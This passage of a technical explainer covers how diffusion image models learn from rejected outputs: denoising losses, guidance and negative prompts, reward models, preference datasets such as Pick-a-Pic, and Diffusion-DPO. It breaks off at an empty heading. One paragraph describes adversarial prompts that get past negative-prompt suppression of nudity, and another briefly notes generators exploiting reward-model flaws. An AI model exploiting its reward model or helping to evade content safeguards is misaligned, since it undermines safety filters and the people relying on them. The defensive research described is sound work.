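# Learning from negative feedback to steer diffusion models away from unwanted outputs

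## How diffusion models make images and what counts as negative feedback

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a user types a description, called the prompt, and the network removes noise in a direction that fits it. Developers train these systems on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, and the results reflect both the good and the bad pictures in them. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list the usual complaints: wrong object counts and colours, blur and visual artefacts, and explicit or violent pictures that can appear even when the user did not ask for them.

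Negative feedback is a record of outputs rejected by people or by automatic judges standing in for them. After the main training, developers can use this record to fine-tune the model, which means training it briefly on a smaller, more selective set of examples, so that it makes fewer images of the rejected kind. They could also fine-tune on good images alone, so studies need to measure what the rejected images add and what harm they do, since a network that learns to avoid some images can get worse at making others.

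### Removing noise step by step

The recipe behind most later image models comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins by ruining a picture on purpose. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix in a little random noise, then a little more, over $T$ steps (Ho and colleagues used 1,000), until only noise remains. No learning happens at this stage, and one can jump straight to any step $t$:

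$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a sample of Gaussian noise the same size as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 (nearly all picture) to almost 0 (nearly all noise). The picture and the noise have equal weight when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5.

Training repeats one exercise millions of times. The program picks an image with its caption $c$, picks a random step $t$, draws some noise, mixes the two, and has the network guess the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared difference between the guess and the truth, averaged over all these random choices:

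$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\varepsilon}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The squared difference for a given image is its denoising error, and almost every method of learning from rejected images works by raising or lowering this error.

Anyone who knew the noise exactly could recover the clean picture with simple algebra, in a single step. The network cannot know it exactly. Many different pictures could lie beneath a heavily noised input, and a squared error favours their average, which looks like a blur. Sampling therefore moves only a short way at a time:

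$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its amount. The sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales, adds a little new noise (none at the last step) and calls the network again. Large shapes settle early and fine detail late. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, trace both the main strength and the main weakness of the approach to this gradual refinement: one can intervene along the way, but one also has to wait. Stable Diffusion and most of its successors do all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network, the autoencoder, turns back into pixels at the end.

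### The velocity form

Many newer models use a variant that Lipman and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced as a more general framework, with diffusion as a special case. Its commonest version, rectified flow, joins picture and noise by a straight line, with $t$ now running from 0 to 1:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

A point moving along that line has the constant velocity $\varepsilon-x_0$, and the network learns to predict the velocity in place of the noise:

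$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\varepsilon}\,\big\|(\varepsilon-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

To make an image, the sampler starts with noise at $t=1$ and steps back to $t=0$. *Steering Fields* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, in which each step of length $\Delta$ is $x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ and adds no new noise.

A straight path takes fewer steps to follow than a curved one, so generation is faster. There is also evidence that it gives better pictures, though the result depended on how often training used each noise level. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, trained 61 formulations on two datasets and ranked them. A straight path with training concentrated on the middle noise levels ranked best, with an average rank of 1.54. With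 all noise levels equally frequent, the straight path averaged 5.67, worse than classic noise prediction at 2.88. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) names Qwen-Image as another model that uses the approach, and *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) gives the same loss for a model that both generates and edits pictures.

Predicting noise and predicting velocity are nearly interchangeable for negative feedback. On the straight path, $x_0=(x_t-t\varepsilon)/(1-t)$, so the velocity equals $(\varepsilon-x_t)/(1-t)$. An error in the predicted noise therefore produces a velocity error $1/(1-t)$ times as large, and a squared error $1/(1-t)^2$ times as large. Esser and colleagues derive the more general result that a velocity loss is a noise loss with different weights on the noise levels, so "denoising error" can refer to either.

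### Why the denoising error replaces the likelihood

Several methods for learning from preferences come from work on language models, and they need to know how probable the model considers a given output. For a language model that writes from left to right this is easy: multiply the probabilities of the successive words. A diffusion model offers no such product. It could have arrived at a finished picture by any of countless noisy routes, and the probability of the picture is an integral over all of them,

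$$p_\theta(x_0)=\int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T,$$

which nobody can compute for a real network. In a flow model one can in principle obtain the density by following the whole path and tracking how it stretches space, but that takes many network evaluations for a single image, far too many to repeat at every training update.

Ho and colleagues instead use an upper bound on the exact negative log-likelihood. The bound splits into one term per step, and each main term is the squared noise error multiplied by a weight that depends on $t$. They then drop the weights, which leaves the simple loss given above. This is the justification for treating a lower denoising error on an image as a sign of higher likelihood, but the link is only approximate. The bound can change without the likelihood changing by the same amount, the simple loss omits the weights, and in practice each update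 estimates the error from a single random noise level and noise sample, so the estimate varies a lot.

Likelihood is a poor proxy for what people see. When Ho and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the weighted bound gave a slightly better likelihood than the simple loss, at most 3.70 bits per colour value against 3.75. But its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, was much worse, at 13.51 against 3.17. Lower is better on both measures. Most of the bits encoded details too fine for the eye. A method that raises the denoising error on a rejected picture therefore affects what viewers see only indirectly, and the error may change without a difference they would notice.

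### Guidance and negative prompts

Long before anyone fine-tuned on rejected images, samplers already contained a subtraction. A network that simply receives a prompt tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition at random, some of the time, with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without it. At each sampling step they call the network twice and combine the answers:

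$$\hat\varepsilon=(1+\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The guidance strength is $\omega$. At $\omega=0$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and increasing $\omega$ moves the result further from the prediction made without a prompt. Common software writes the same rule as $\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_\varnothing)$, with a "guidance scale" $s=\omega+1$, so the familiar setting of 7.5 means $\omega=6.5$. Because the weights on the two predictions sum to 1, the same rule works for velocities as well as noise.

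Bayes' theorem motivates the rule. The ratio $p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$ acts as an implicit classifier of how well the picture fits the prompt, and guidance favours pictures that this classifier scores highly. Ho and Salimans warn that the theorem inspired the rule more than it proves it, since the difference between two network outputs need not match the gradient of any real classifier. They also report that guidance improves individual samples but reduces variety.

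A negative prompt exploits the minus sign. The user replaces the empty prompt with a description of what to avoid, $c_-$:

$$\hat\varepsilon=(1+\omega)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\omega\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_-)$$

The subtracted prediction is called the negative branch. Typical negative prompts for it are "low resolution" and "distorted". Using a negative prompt doesn't change the model's weights, although some later methods use a separately trained model for the negative branch.

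The subtraction doesn't work equally well at every sampling step. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked which regions of the picture each word attended to over 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 2. In one example, attention for the word "glasses" settled on the woman's face within four steps when the word was in an ordinary prompt, but took until the eighth when it was in a negative prompt. Before the subtraction, the two branches share only the noisy image, so the negative branch can't cancel an object until it has started to form. Applying a negative prompt too early can even add the object. When the researchers used "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that would otherwise have had none.

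Negative prompting can fail worse under attack. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, consider prompts that an adversary crafts to elicit, say, nudity without naming it. Such a prompt can bring the predictions for the prompt and the negative prompt close together. If they coincide, the formula above reduces to $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_-)$, the prediction for the unwanted content. Jain and colleagues found that the gap between the predictions was smaller for adversarial prompts than for harmless ones throughout sampling. Their partial remedy starts from the empty-prompt prediction and adds only the scaled difference, $\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_{c_-})$, so that when the difference vanishes the sampler is left with the neutral empty-prompt prediction.

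### What makes an image a negative example

A negative prompt describes a fault in words, while feedback on images supplies examples, which come in several forms. An annotator may choose between two images for the same prompt, and the chosen image is called preferred and the other dispreferred. The annotator may instead give a single image a binary label, desirable or undesirable. A person or a network may score images, and a developer then treats low scores as negative. Someone may also assemble a set of forbidden images, such as explicit photographs, without comparing or ranking them. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) adds ranked lists of several images, which extend the paired comparison.

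These forms of feedback differ in how they treat two good images. Suppose the prompt is "a lighthouse at dusk" and the model returns two attractive pictures, both sharp and faithful to the prompt, but the annotator slightly prefers the warmer light in one. A paired comparison records the other as dispreferred, although nothing is wrong with it. Binary labels mark both as desirable, so there is no negative example. Scores of 8.1 and 8.0 make neither picture negative unless the developer converts the scores into pairs, which again makes the lower-scoring picture dispreferred. Neither picture belongs in a forbidden set. The opposite case is in principle just as common, where both pictures have mangled hands and a paired comparison still records one as preferred.

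So "dispreferred" means worse than the alternative, not necessarily bad. The label also doesn't show why a picture lost. When Esser and colleagues compared finished models, they asked raters separately which picture followed the prompt better, which was more beautiful and which spelled its text correctly. A picture may well win on one of these questions and lose on another, and a single overall choice doesn't record the difference.

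### The Bradley-Terry model and reward models

The usual mathematical account of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each image $x$ has some hidden quality for a prompt, the reward $r(c,x)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $x^w$ to $x^l$ depends only on the difference:

$$p(x^w\succ x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

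Rewards of 9 and 8 give a probability of about 0.73, and so do rewards of 2 and 1, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a pair of excellent pictures from a pair of poor ones. If the lighthouse pictures have rewards that differ by 0.1, the model predicts a split of roughly 52 to 48, but the dataset records a winner and a loser just as it would if the rewards were far apart.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from many recorded choices. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big)$ over the dataset, which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves this loss unchanged, so training only on pairs doesn't set a score below which an image counts as bad. Developers who want such a threshold have to choose it themselves.

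Papers often use the same few reward models. ImageReward predicts how people would rate an image for its prompt. Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and its update, HPSv2.1, predict which images people will prefer for a prompt. PickScore does the same, but was trained on choices made by people generating images for themselves. Each model takes a prompt and an image and returns one number, but scores from different models are not comparable. Papers often add an aesthetic score, which rates the image without using the prompt. Developers use all these models to label images, as training targets, and to evaluate results. Using them for more than one of these purposes causes problems in evaluation.

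In *ReNeg*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to compare an empty negative prompt, a handwritten one and a learned one. The learned prompt is a vector that replaces the negative text, and they adjusted it by gradient descent to raise the HPSv2.1 score. They also reproduced Diffusion-DPO, which fine-tunes the whole model on pairs of preferred and dispreferred images. The scores below are for Parti-Prompts, a standard list of test prompts.

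| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| empty negative prompt | 25.67 | 18.40 |
| handwritten negative prompt | 26.79 | 19.14 |
| Diffusion-DPO fine-tuning | 26.62 | 19.48 |
| learned negative vector | 29.16 | 19.90 |

A short handwritten prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on pairs, slightly ahead on one score and behind on the other. This makes it a useful baseline for judging whether training on negative examples is worth the trouble. The learned vector's gain over the empty prompt is about three times the handwritten prompt's gain on HPSv2.1 and about twice on PickScore. The HPSv2.1 result deserves more caution because the vector was trained on that score but not on PickScore.

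### The reference model

Fine-tuning toward a reward, or away from rejected images, can carry a model far from everything it learned before. The customary safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the network from before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, in which the model $p_\theta$ seeks a high reward but pays for its distance from the reference $p_{\text{ref}}$:

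$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

For diffusion models the exact probabilities are again out of reach, so the comparison runs through the denoising error. Give both networks the same image, noise and noise level, and subtract:

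$$\text{relative error}=\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

If the reference model has an error of 0.10 on an image and the fine-tuned model has an error of 0.12, the relative error is +0.02, and the image has presumably become less likely. A negative value suggests it has become more likely. The subtraction matters because some images are harder to denoise than others. A busy street has a higher raw error than a clear sky, regardless of which image people prefer.

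### How this differs from other ways of avoiding unwanted images

Preference-based fine-tuning changes a model's weights in response to judgements about particular images. Filtering the training data acts earlier, by removing unwanted pictures so that the model never learns from them. Esser and colleagues used both methods. They removed explicit images, images with low predicted aesthetic ratings and near-duplicates before training at scale, and tuned the model on preferences afterwards. Blocking happens after generation, when a separate classifier checks the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks a rule. This leaves the generator as capable of producing the picture as before. A negative prompt acts during sampling and affects only the images generated with it.

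Concept erasure is the approach closest to learning from negative feedback. It starts from a named target, such as nudity or a certain artist's style, and tries to stop the model from depicting it. Jain and colleagues divide the methods into fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights without training, and interventions at sampling time. They note that changes to the weights can damage unrelated concepts and are hard to undo. Erasure by fine-tuning may use much the same techniques as learning from rejected images, and the two overlap for unsafe content. But erasure needs a name for what it removes, while an annotator can reject an image without being able to say what is wrong with it.

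## Where dispreferred images and labels come from

Much of the research on learning from rejected images relies on one public dataset, Pick-a-Pic, which records people's choices while generating pictures for themselves. Researchers have also used yes-or-no labels collected in a few minutes, rankings by reward models, and deliberately wrong captions. These sources differ greatly in cost and in what counts as a "negative".

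### Choices by people making their own images

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application where a user types a prompt and receives two images. The user picks the better one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), at a range of guidance scales.

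Because the winner stays on the screen, one image can appear in several comparisons. If a person chooses it over two others and then rejects it for a third, the dataset lists it as preferred twice and dispreferred once. Some dispreferred images are therefore ones the same person had just chosen.

The researchers recruited unpaid users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. They argue that people who want a picture for their own purposes write more varied prompts than crowd workers and know better which result suits them. To limit careless or abusive use, they required a Gmail or Discord login, capped each user at 1,000 interactions (a limit they raised from time to time), and banned people who judged implausibly fast, ran several copies of the application or generated explicit content. In a pilot, showing two images and allowing ties led to better engagement and agreement between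 raters than showing two or four images without ties.

A tie is useful for training a reward model because it shows that two images should get similar scores. Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, on these choices, with a target of 0.5 for each image in a tied pair. But fine-tuning a diffusion model on pairs requires a winner and a loser, so a tie supplies no negative example.

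By the time the paper was written, the application had logged 968,965 choices by 6,394 users. Later fine-tuning studies mostly use version 2. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on training generators that need only a few sampling steps, reports that this version has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. That is about 14 pairs per prompt.

For ImageReward, crowd workers ranked images according to written criteria, which yielded 136,892 examples from 8,878 prompts. In an earlier project, crowd workers gave about 30,000 answers on whether single images were good or bad, using template prompts about counts, colours and backgrounds. A rejection in that project has a fairly definite meaning, such as the wrong number of dogs, while a rejection in Pick-a-Pic means only that someone preferred another image. For safety work, researchers can build matched pairs of safe and unsafe images. For D3PO, a fine-tuning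 method that doesn't use a reward model, people labelled the diffusion model's own output.

### A few minutes of yes-or-no labels

For a narrow, clearly visible fault, very few labels may be enough. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, left the diffusion model untouched and trained only a small reward model. A person looked at generated images one by one and marked each as acceptable or not. The reward model learned to estimate $r(x)$, the probability that an image is acceptable, and the aim was to sample from

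$$p_{\text{censored}}(x)\propto p(x)\,r(x)$$

where $p$ is the original model's distribution. An image with $r=0.01$ thus becomes a hundred times rarer relative to one with $r=1$. To approximate this, the sampler adjusts the predicted noise at every step:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log r$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would most increase its estimated chance of being acceptable, and $w$ sets how far the sampler moves in that direction. A reward network trained on clean images performs poorly on noisy ones, so for watermarks, bedrooms and stray text the researchers applied it to the clean image that the diffusion model predicts from the current noisy one.

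| Model and unwanted feature | Bad images used | Labelling time | Bad outputs before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: sevens with a crossbar | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Churches: stock-photo watermarks | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Tench (a fish): human faces | 30 | at most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Bedrooms: visibly broken rooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
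| Stable Diffusion 1.4, "A photo of a human": stray text | 100 | at most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Most of the labelling time went into finding bad images, because the annotator had to label about 900 bedroom images to collect 100 broken ones. Adding the leftover good images to the training set was of limited help. In the watermark task, a reward model trained on 30 bad and 30 good images left watermarks on 3.02% of outputs, while one trained on the same bad images and a larger pool of good ones left them on 3.84%. Yoon and colleagues did better by training five reward models, each on all 30 bad images and its own random draw of 30 good ones. They multiplied the models' scores, so a low score from any one model marks the image as bad. This reduced the share of watermarked outputs to 1.36%, and also repeating each sampling step reduced it to 0.76%.

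The fish experiment shows the value of collecting negatives from the current system's mistakes. Photographs of tench usually include the angler, so the model had learned to draw faces with the fish. After one round of labels, 17.8% of outputs still had faces. The annotator then labelled images from the corrected sampler in two more rounds, and the rate fell to 7.5% and then 2.2%. When the same number of training images came from the original model and were labelled all at once, 6.8% of outputs had faces. More elaborate sampling lowered the rate from 2.2% to 1.0%.

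Discarding images with low reward scores worked less well than using the reward model to guide sampling. With the first-round reward model and a strict threshold, discarding kept only 25.5% of the images, and 29.8% of those still had faces. When the same model guided sampling, 17.8% of the images had faces.

These are large effects for so little labelling, but they concern faults that a person can define in advance. The researchers labelled the images themselves, using a written definition of a "broken" bedroom. They checked the variety of the remaining images only by eye, and they tested a text-to-image model on a single prompt. Evaluation required thousands of human labels, far more than training did. The method doesn't try to improve images that are already acceptable, and there is little reason to expect that a hundred labels would capture a general sense of beauty.

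### Ranking, filtering and grading with a reward model

A developer can use a reward model to find negative examples by generating two or more images for a prompt, scoring them, and marking the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred. This takes little more compute than generating the images. Kirstain and colleagues trained one such model, PickScore, in under an hour on eight GPUs. They tested it by generating 100 images for each of 100 prompts and keeping the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Raters preferred that image to an ordinary output in 71.4% of comparisons.

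This is good evidence about the top of the ranking but weaker evidence about the bottom, where the negatives come from, because nobody compared the lowest-scoring images. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often favoured the more attractive image, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well. The automatic label then marks the more faithful image as dispreferred. Some later methods score new samples this way throughout training, and one, Self-NPO, obtains negatives without any labels.

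A reward model can also select among pairs that people have already labelled. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared the PickScores of the two images in each Pick-a-Pic pair and found that the difference was small in most pairs. In one pair with a large difference, for a prompt about a cat knight, only one image had a cat. When the difference was small, the images usually differed only in style, and another annotator could easily have chosen the other image.

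Keeping only the pairs with the largest differences has a side effect, since those pairs tend to come from worse prompts. Yang and colleagues asked a language model to rate prompts from 0 to 10 for clarity, suitable difficulty and absence of harmful content. The average was 6.81 for the whole dataset but 5.71 for pairs chosen by score difference alone. They therefore ranked each pair by

$$|r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)|+a\,q(c)+b\log d(c)$$

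where $q(c)$ is the language model's rating of the prompt and $d(c)$ is the prompt's distance from a near neighbour among the other prompts, so that unusual prompts rank higher. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance. They also limited how many pairs could share a prompt, starting at five.

Fine-tuning SDXL on less than 0.5% of the data, or at most about 4,300 pairs, took under 1% of the GPU time that the full dataset required. Raters preferred the resulting model's images 17% more than those of the model trained on the full dataset. For neutral prompts, the filtered data also reduced harmful outputs by more than half compared with the full dataset. The human comparison matters because the data was selected using PickScore, so a better PickScore alone would prove little.

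However, because the formula takes the absolute difference, a pair still ranks high when the user chose an image that PickScore rates far below the other image. In such pairs either the label or the reward model is probably wrong, so the filter removes pairs with similar scores more reliably than it removes mistakes.

Close pairs can instead stay in the dataset with less weight. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace the all-or-nothing label with a degree of preference. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, scores both images with PickScore and treats the higher-scoring one as the winner. It rescales the scores so that the highest in the dataset is 0 and the lowest is −1, and converts the two rescaled scores $s^w$ and $s^l$ into a probability:

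$$p=\frac{e^{s^w}}{e^{s^w}+e^{s^l}}$$

Ordinary pairwise training pushes apart the relative errors of the two images. SmPO-Diffusion multiplies the difference between those errors by $\gamma(2p-1)$, with $\gamma=10$ in the main experiments. If the rescaled scores are equal, $p$ is 0.5 and the factor is zero, so the pair doesn't change the model. A score difference of 0.02 gives a factor of about 0.1, and a difference of 0.2 gives a factor of about 1, the same strength as an ordinary label.

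Graded labels account for a small share of SmPO-Diffusion's improvement over Diffusion-DPO on HPSv2.1, and roughly a quarter on PickScore, which was used to produce the labels. The method also changes how training estimates the noisy versions of each image, and Lu and colleagues tested the parts one after another on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-DPO scored 25.11 on HPSv2.1. The better noise estimates raised this to 29.01, and the graded labels raised it to 29.31. The same steps raised PickScore from 21.29 to 21.87 and then to 22.08.

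The choice of scorer also affects what the model learns. When the researchers took the grades from an aesthetic scorer that does not use the prompt, the aesthetic score rose from 5.831 to 5.958, but the match between text and image, measured by the vision-language model CLIP, fell from 37.19 to 36.16. The degree of preference here is one network's estimate of average taste, and no person was asked how strongly they felt.

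### Wrong captions in place of bad images

All the methods so far need at least one worse image. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs the same image with a worse caption. Its method, Text Preference Optimization, starts from good images with accurate captions and uses a language model to rewrite each caption so that it no longer fits. Under four rules, the model can change which objects appear and how many ("three trees" becomes "five trees"), their material or style, their position or movement, or the wider setting, such as the weather.

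Training lowers the denoising error on an image under the right caption relative to its error under the wrong one. The negative example is the mismatch between image and caption, not a dispreferred image. Producing the wrong caption requires a call to a language model, but the label is much more specific than a choice between two images because the developer knows what changed.

Xian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a million captioned images until it stopped improving, then continued training it in different ways. For a version of Diffusion-DPO, they had the model generate a dispreferred image from each wrong caption and used the original image as the preferred one. The table gives the percentage of HPSv2 test prompts on which each model scored higher than the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5.

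| Training | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good images only | 76.25 | 52.00 | 75.75 | 76.00 |
| then images generated from wrong captions as negatives | 77.00 | 54.75 | 59.00 | 70.00 |
| then wrong captions as negatives | 83.25 | 56.00 | 79.00 | 82.25 |

The first row matters most because it gives the scores for good images without any negatives. Using wrong captions as negatives added 3 to 7 points. Generated negative images slightly improved two scores but considerably harmed the other two, so adding negatives can be worse than using none.

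A second comparison, using the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic, is less favourable to the method. Xian and colleagues took the results of competing methods from another paper. On the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, the pairwise version of their method beat the original model in 62.60% of cases by CLIP score, against 58.80% for Diffusion-DPO with human-labelled pairs. But by HPS score, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images reached 84.20%, while training with wrong captions reached 75.80%. The method seems to help most reliably with following the prompt, which is all the labels concern. The CLIP result fell when the researchers left out the edits to objects and counts. Leaving out the spatial edits improved some scores, perhaps because "left" and "right" are often ambiguous in a picture.

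Xian and colleagues found that image quality got worse after several training steps when the term for the wrong caption had no limit, so they capped that term. Wrong captions also can't train the model to avoid a fault such as a six-fingered hand unless someone thinks to describe the fault in words.

### What one pair can teach

A single choice can have several explanations. Suppose a user asks for "two red bicycles against a white wall" and chooses the first of two pictures.

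| Feature | Preferred image | Dispreferred image | Lesson if this feature decided the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of bicycles | two | three | match the count in the prompt |
| light | warm evening sun | flat and grey | use warmer light |
| focus | slightly soft | sharp | make images softer |

The first lesson is right for almost everyone. The second may be this user's taste, and it would be a bad rule for a prompt about a foggy morning. The third is almost certainly false, since the user probably accepted the soft focus to get the correct count. Training treats all three the same way because the denoising error covers the entire picture. Lowering the error on the preferred image makes two bicycles, warm light and soft focus all more likely, and raising it on the other image makes both the third bicycle and the sharpness less likely. Splitting the pair into binary labels doesn't solve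 the problem, because the whole second picture is then labeled undesirable, including its sharpness.

Training on many pairs can partly separate the features users prefer from those that merely happen to differ between two images. If sharp images win about as often as they lose, the effect of sharpness should roughly cancel out, while the effect of correct object counts accumulates because images with correct counts keep winning. This fails for features that regularly occur together. In Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues found that SDXL images made with a guidance scale of 9 usually beat those made with a scale of 3. A higher scale ties the image more closely to the prompt but also makes it more vivid. A user may have chosen such an image for its accuracy, but a model trained on many of these pairs can learn to favor vividness as well, and more pairs of the same kind would reinforce that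 preference.

Better-designed labels can separate the features. A wrong caption that changes only "two" to "three" isolates the count, and a binary label for one named fault, like the one Yoon and colleagues used, isolates that fault. Researchers can also ask raters about accuracy and beauty separately, as Esser and colleagues did. All these options require someone to decide beforehand which features matter, which isn't necessary when raters simply choose which of two images they prefer.

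### Disagreement between raters

Another user might have chosen the picture with three bicycles because it was sharp. To test how well outsiders could predict such choices, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to judge pairs from the Pick-a-Pic test set. A judgement earned one point if it matched the original user's choice and half a point if exactly one of the two was a tie. The outsiders scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. PickScore scored 70.5%, which Kirstain et al. call superhuman, though they note that the outsiders did not know the idea behind the prompt.

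A user may have had a particular scene in mind and chosen correctly for it, while an outsider who sees only a short prompt has to guess. The low human score therefore doesn't show that a third of the labels are mistakes. Whether a label is a mistake or a personal preference makes little difference for a model that will serve other people, because it too receives only the prompt. But it does affect the remedy, because asking users to take more care would reduce careless clicks but not differences of taste.

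Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, so researchers can study those differences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) groups the choices by person, takes the 631 users with the most pairs, and sets aside 50 pairs from each to test whether a reward fitted to that person predicts their unseen choices. Fine-tuning a single model on everyone's pairs ignores the identifiers. Where two people consistently disagree, their pairs pull the model in opposite directions, and the person who submitted more pairs has more influence. Users averaged about 150 choices each, but the limit per account was 1,000 at first and later rose.

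Biases shared by many users are harder to deal with because they don't cancel out. Lu and colleagues warn that models trained on Pick-a-Pic may draw overly feminised people for prompts that don't mention gender, which they trace to stereotypes in the data. Filtering out close calls would not remove such a bias if the users who share it choose decisively.

### Outdated pairs

The quality of a preferred image is limited by the model that generated it. Pick-a-Pic's images date from 2023, and a newer model may produce better images than most of the preferred ones in the dataset. Xian and colleagues raise this as a general drawback of human preference data, since developers may have to collect the choices again when they change the model.

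In *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) train one network on both preferred and dispreferred images from Pick-a-Pic. Their method, Diff-SNPO, raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.28 to 5.63, but lowered SDXL's from 5.89 to 5.81. They argue that SDXL's score fell because the preferred images, though better than the dispreferred ones, are less attractive than what SDXL already produces.

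The training method probably matters too, not just the data, which Tee and colleagues blame. In their own table, Diff-NPO, an earlier method that trains a second model on reversed pairs, learned from the same dataset and raised SDXL's aesthetic score to 5.94.

Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the claim about the data, because their results include a model fine-tuned without negatives. The scores below are medians over the 3,200 HPSv2 test prompts.

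| Model | Training on Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 20.83 | 23.61 | −0.078 |
| | preferred images only | 21.64 | 28.60 | 0.738 |
| | pairs (Diffusion-DPO) | 21.29 | 25.11 | 0.195 |
| SDXL | none | 22.75 | 28.45 | 0.881 |
| | preferred images only | 22.17 | 28.39 | 0.756 |
| | pairs (Diffusion-DPO) | 23.13 | 30.06 | 1.184 |

The preferred images were better than the older model's own outputs, and imitating them worked better than learning from pairs. For SDXL, imitation lowered all three scores, though the drop on HPSv2.1 was tiny, while learning from pairs still improved the model. Comparing two mediocre images can show a model how to improve even when neither is worth copying, and here the dispreferred image supplies information that the preferred one alone does not. All these figures come from automatic scorers, and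 PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so they are weaker evidence than a test with people would be.

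## Learning from pairs of preferred and dispreferred images

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard way to fine-tune a diffusion model on pairs. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues developed for language models. Before DPO, developers usually trained a reward model on people's choices, then used reinforcement learning to sample outputs from the generator, score them and adjust its weights toward higher scores. Lai and colleagues explain that this reinforcement learning needs fresh samples for every update and several large networks running together, and that the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on the recorded pairs.

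### From a reward to a loss on pairs

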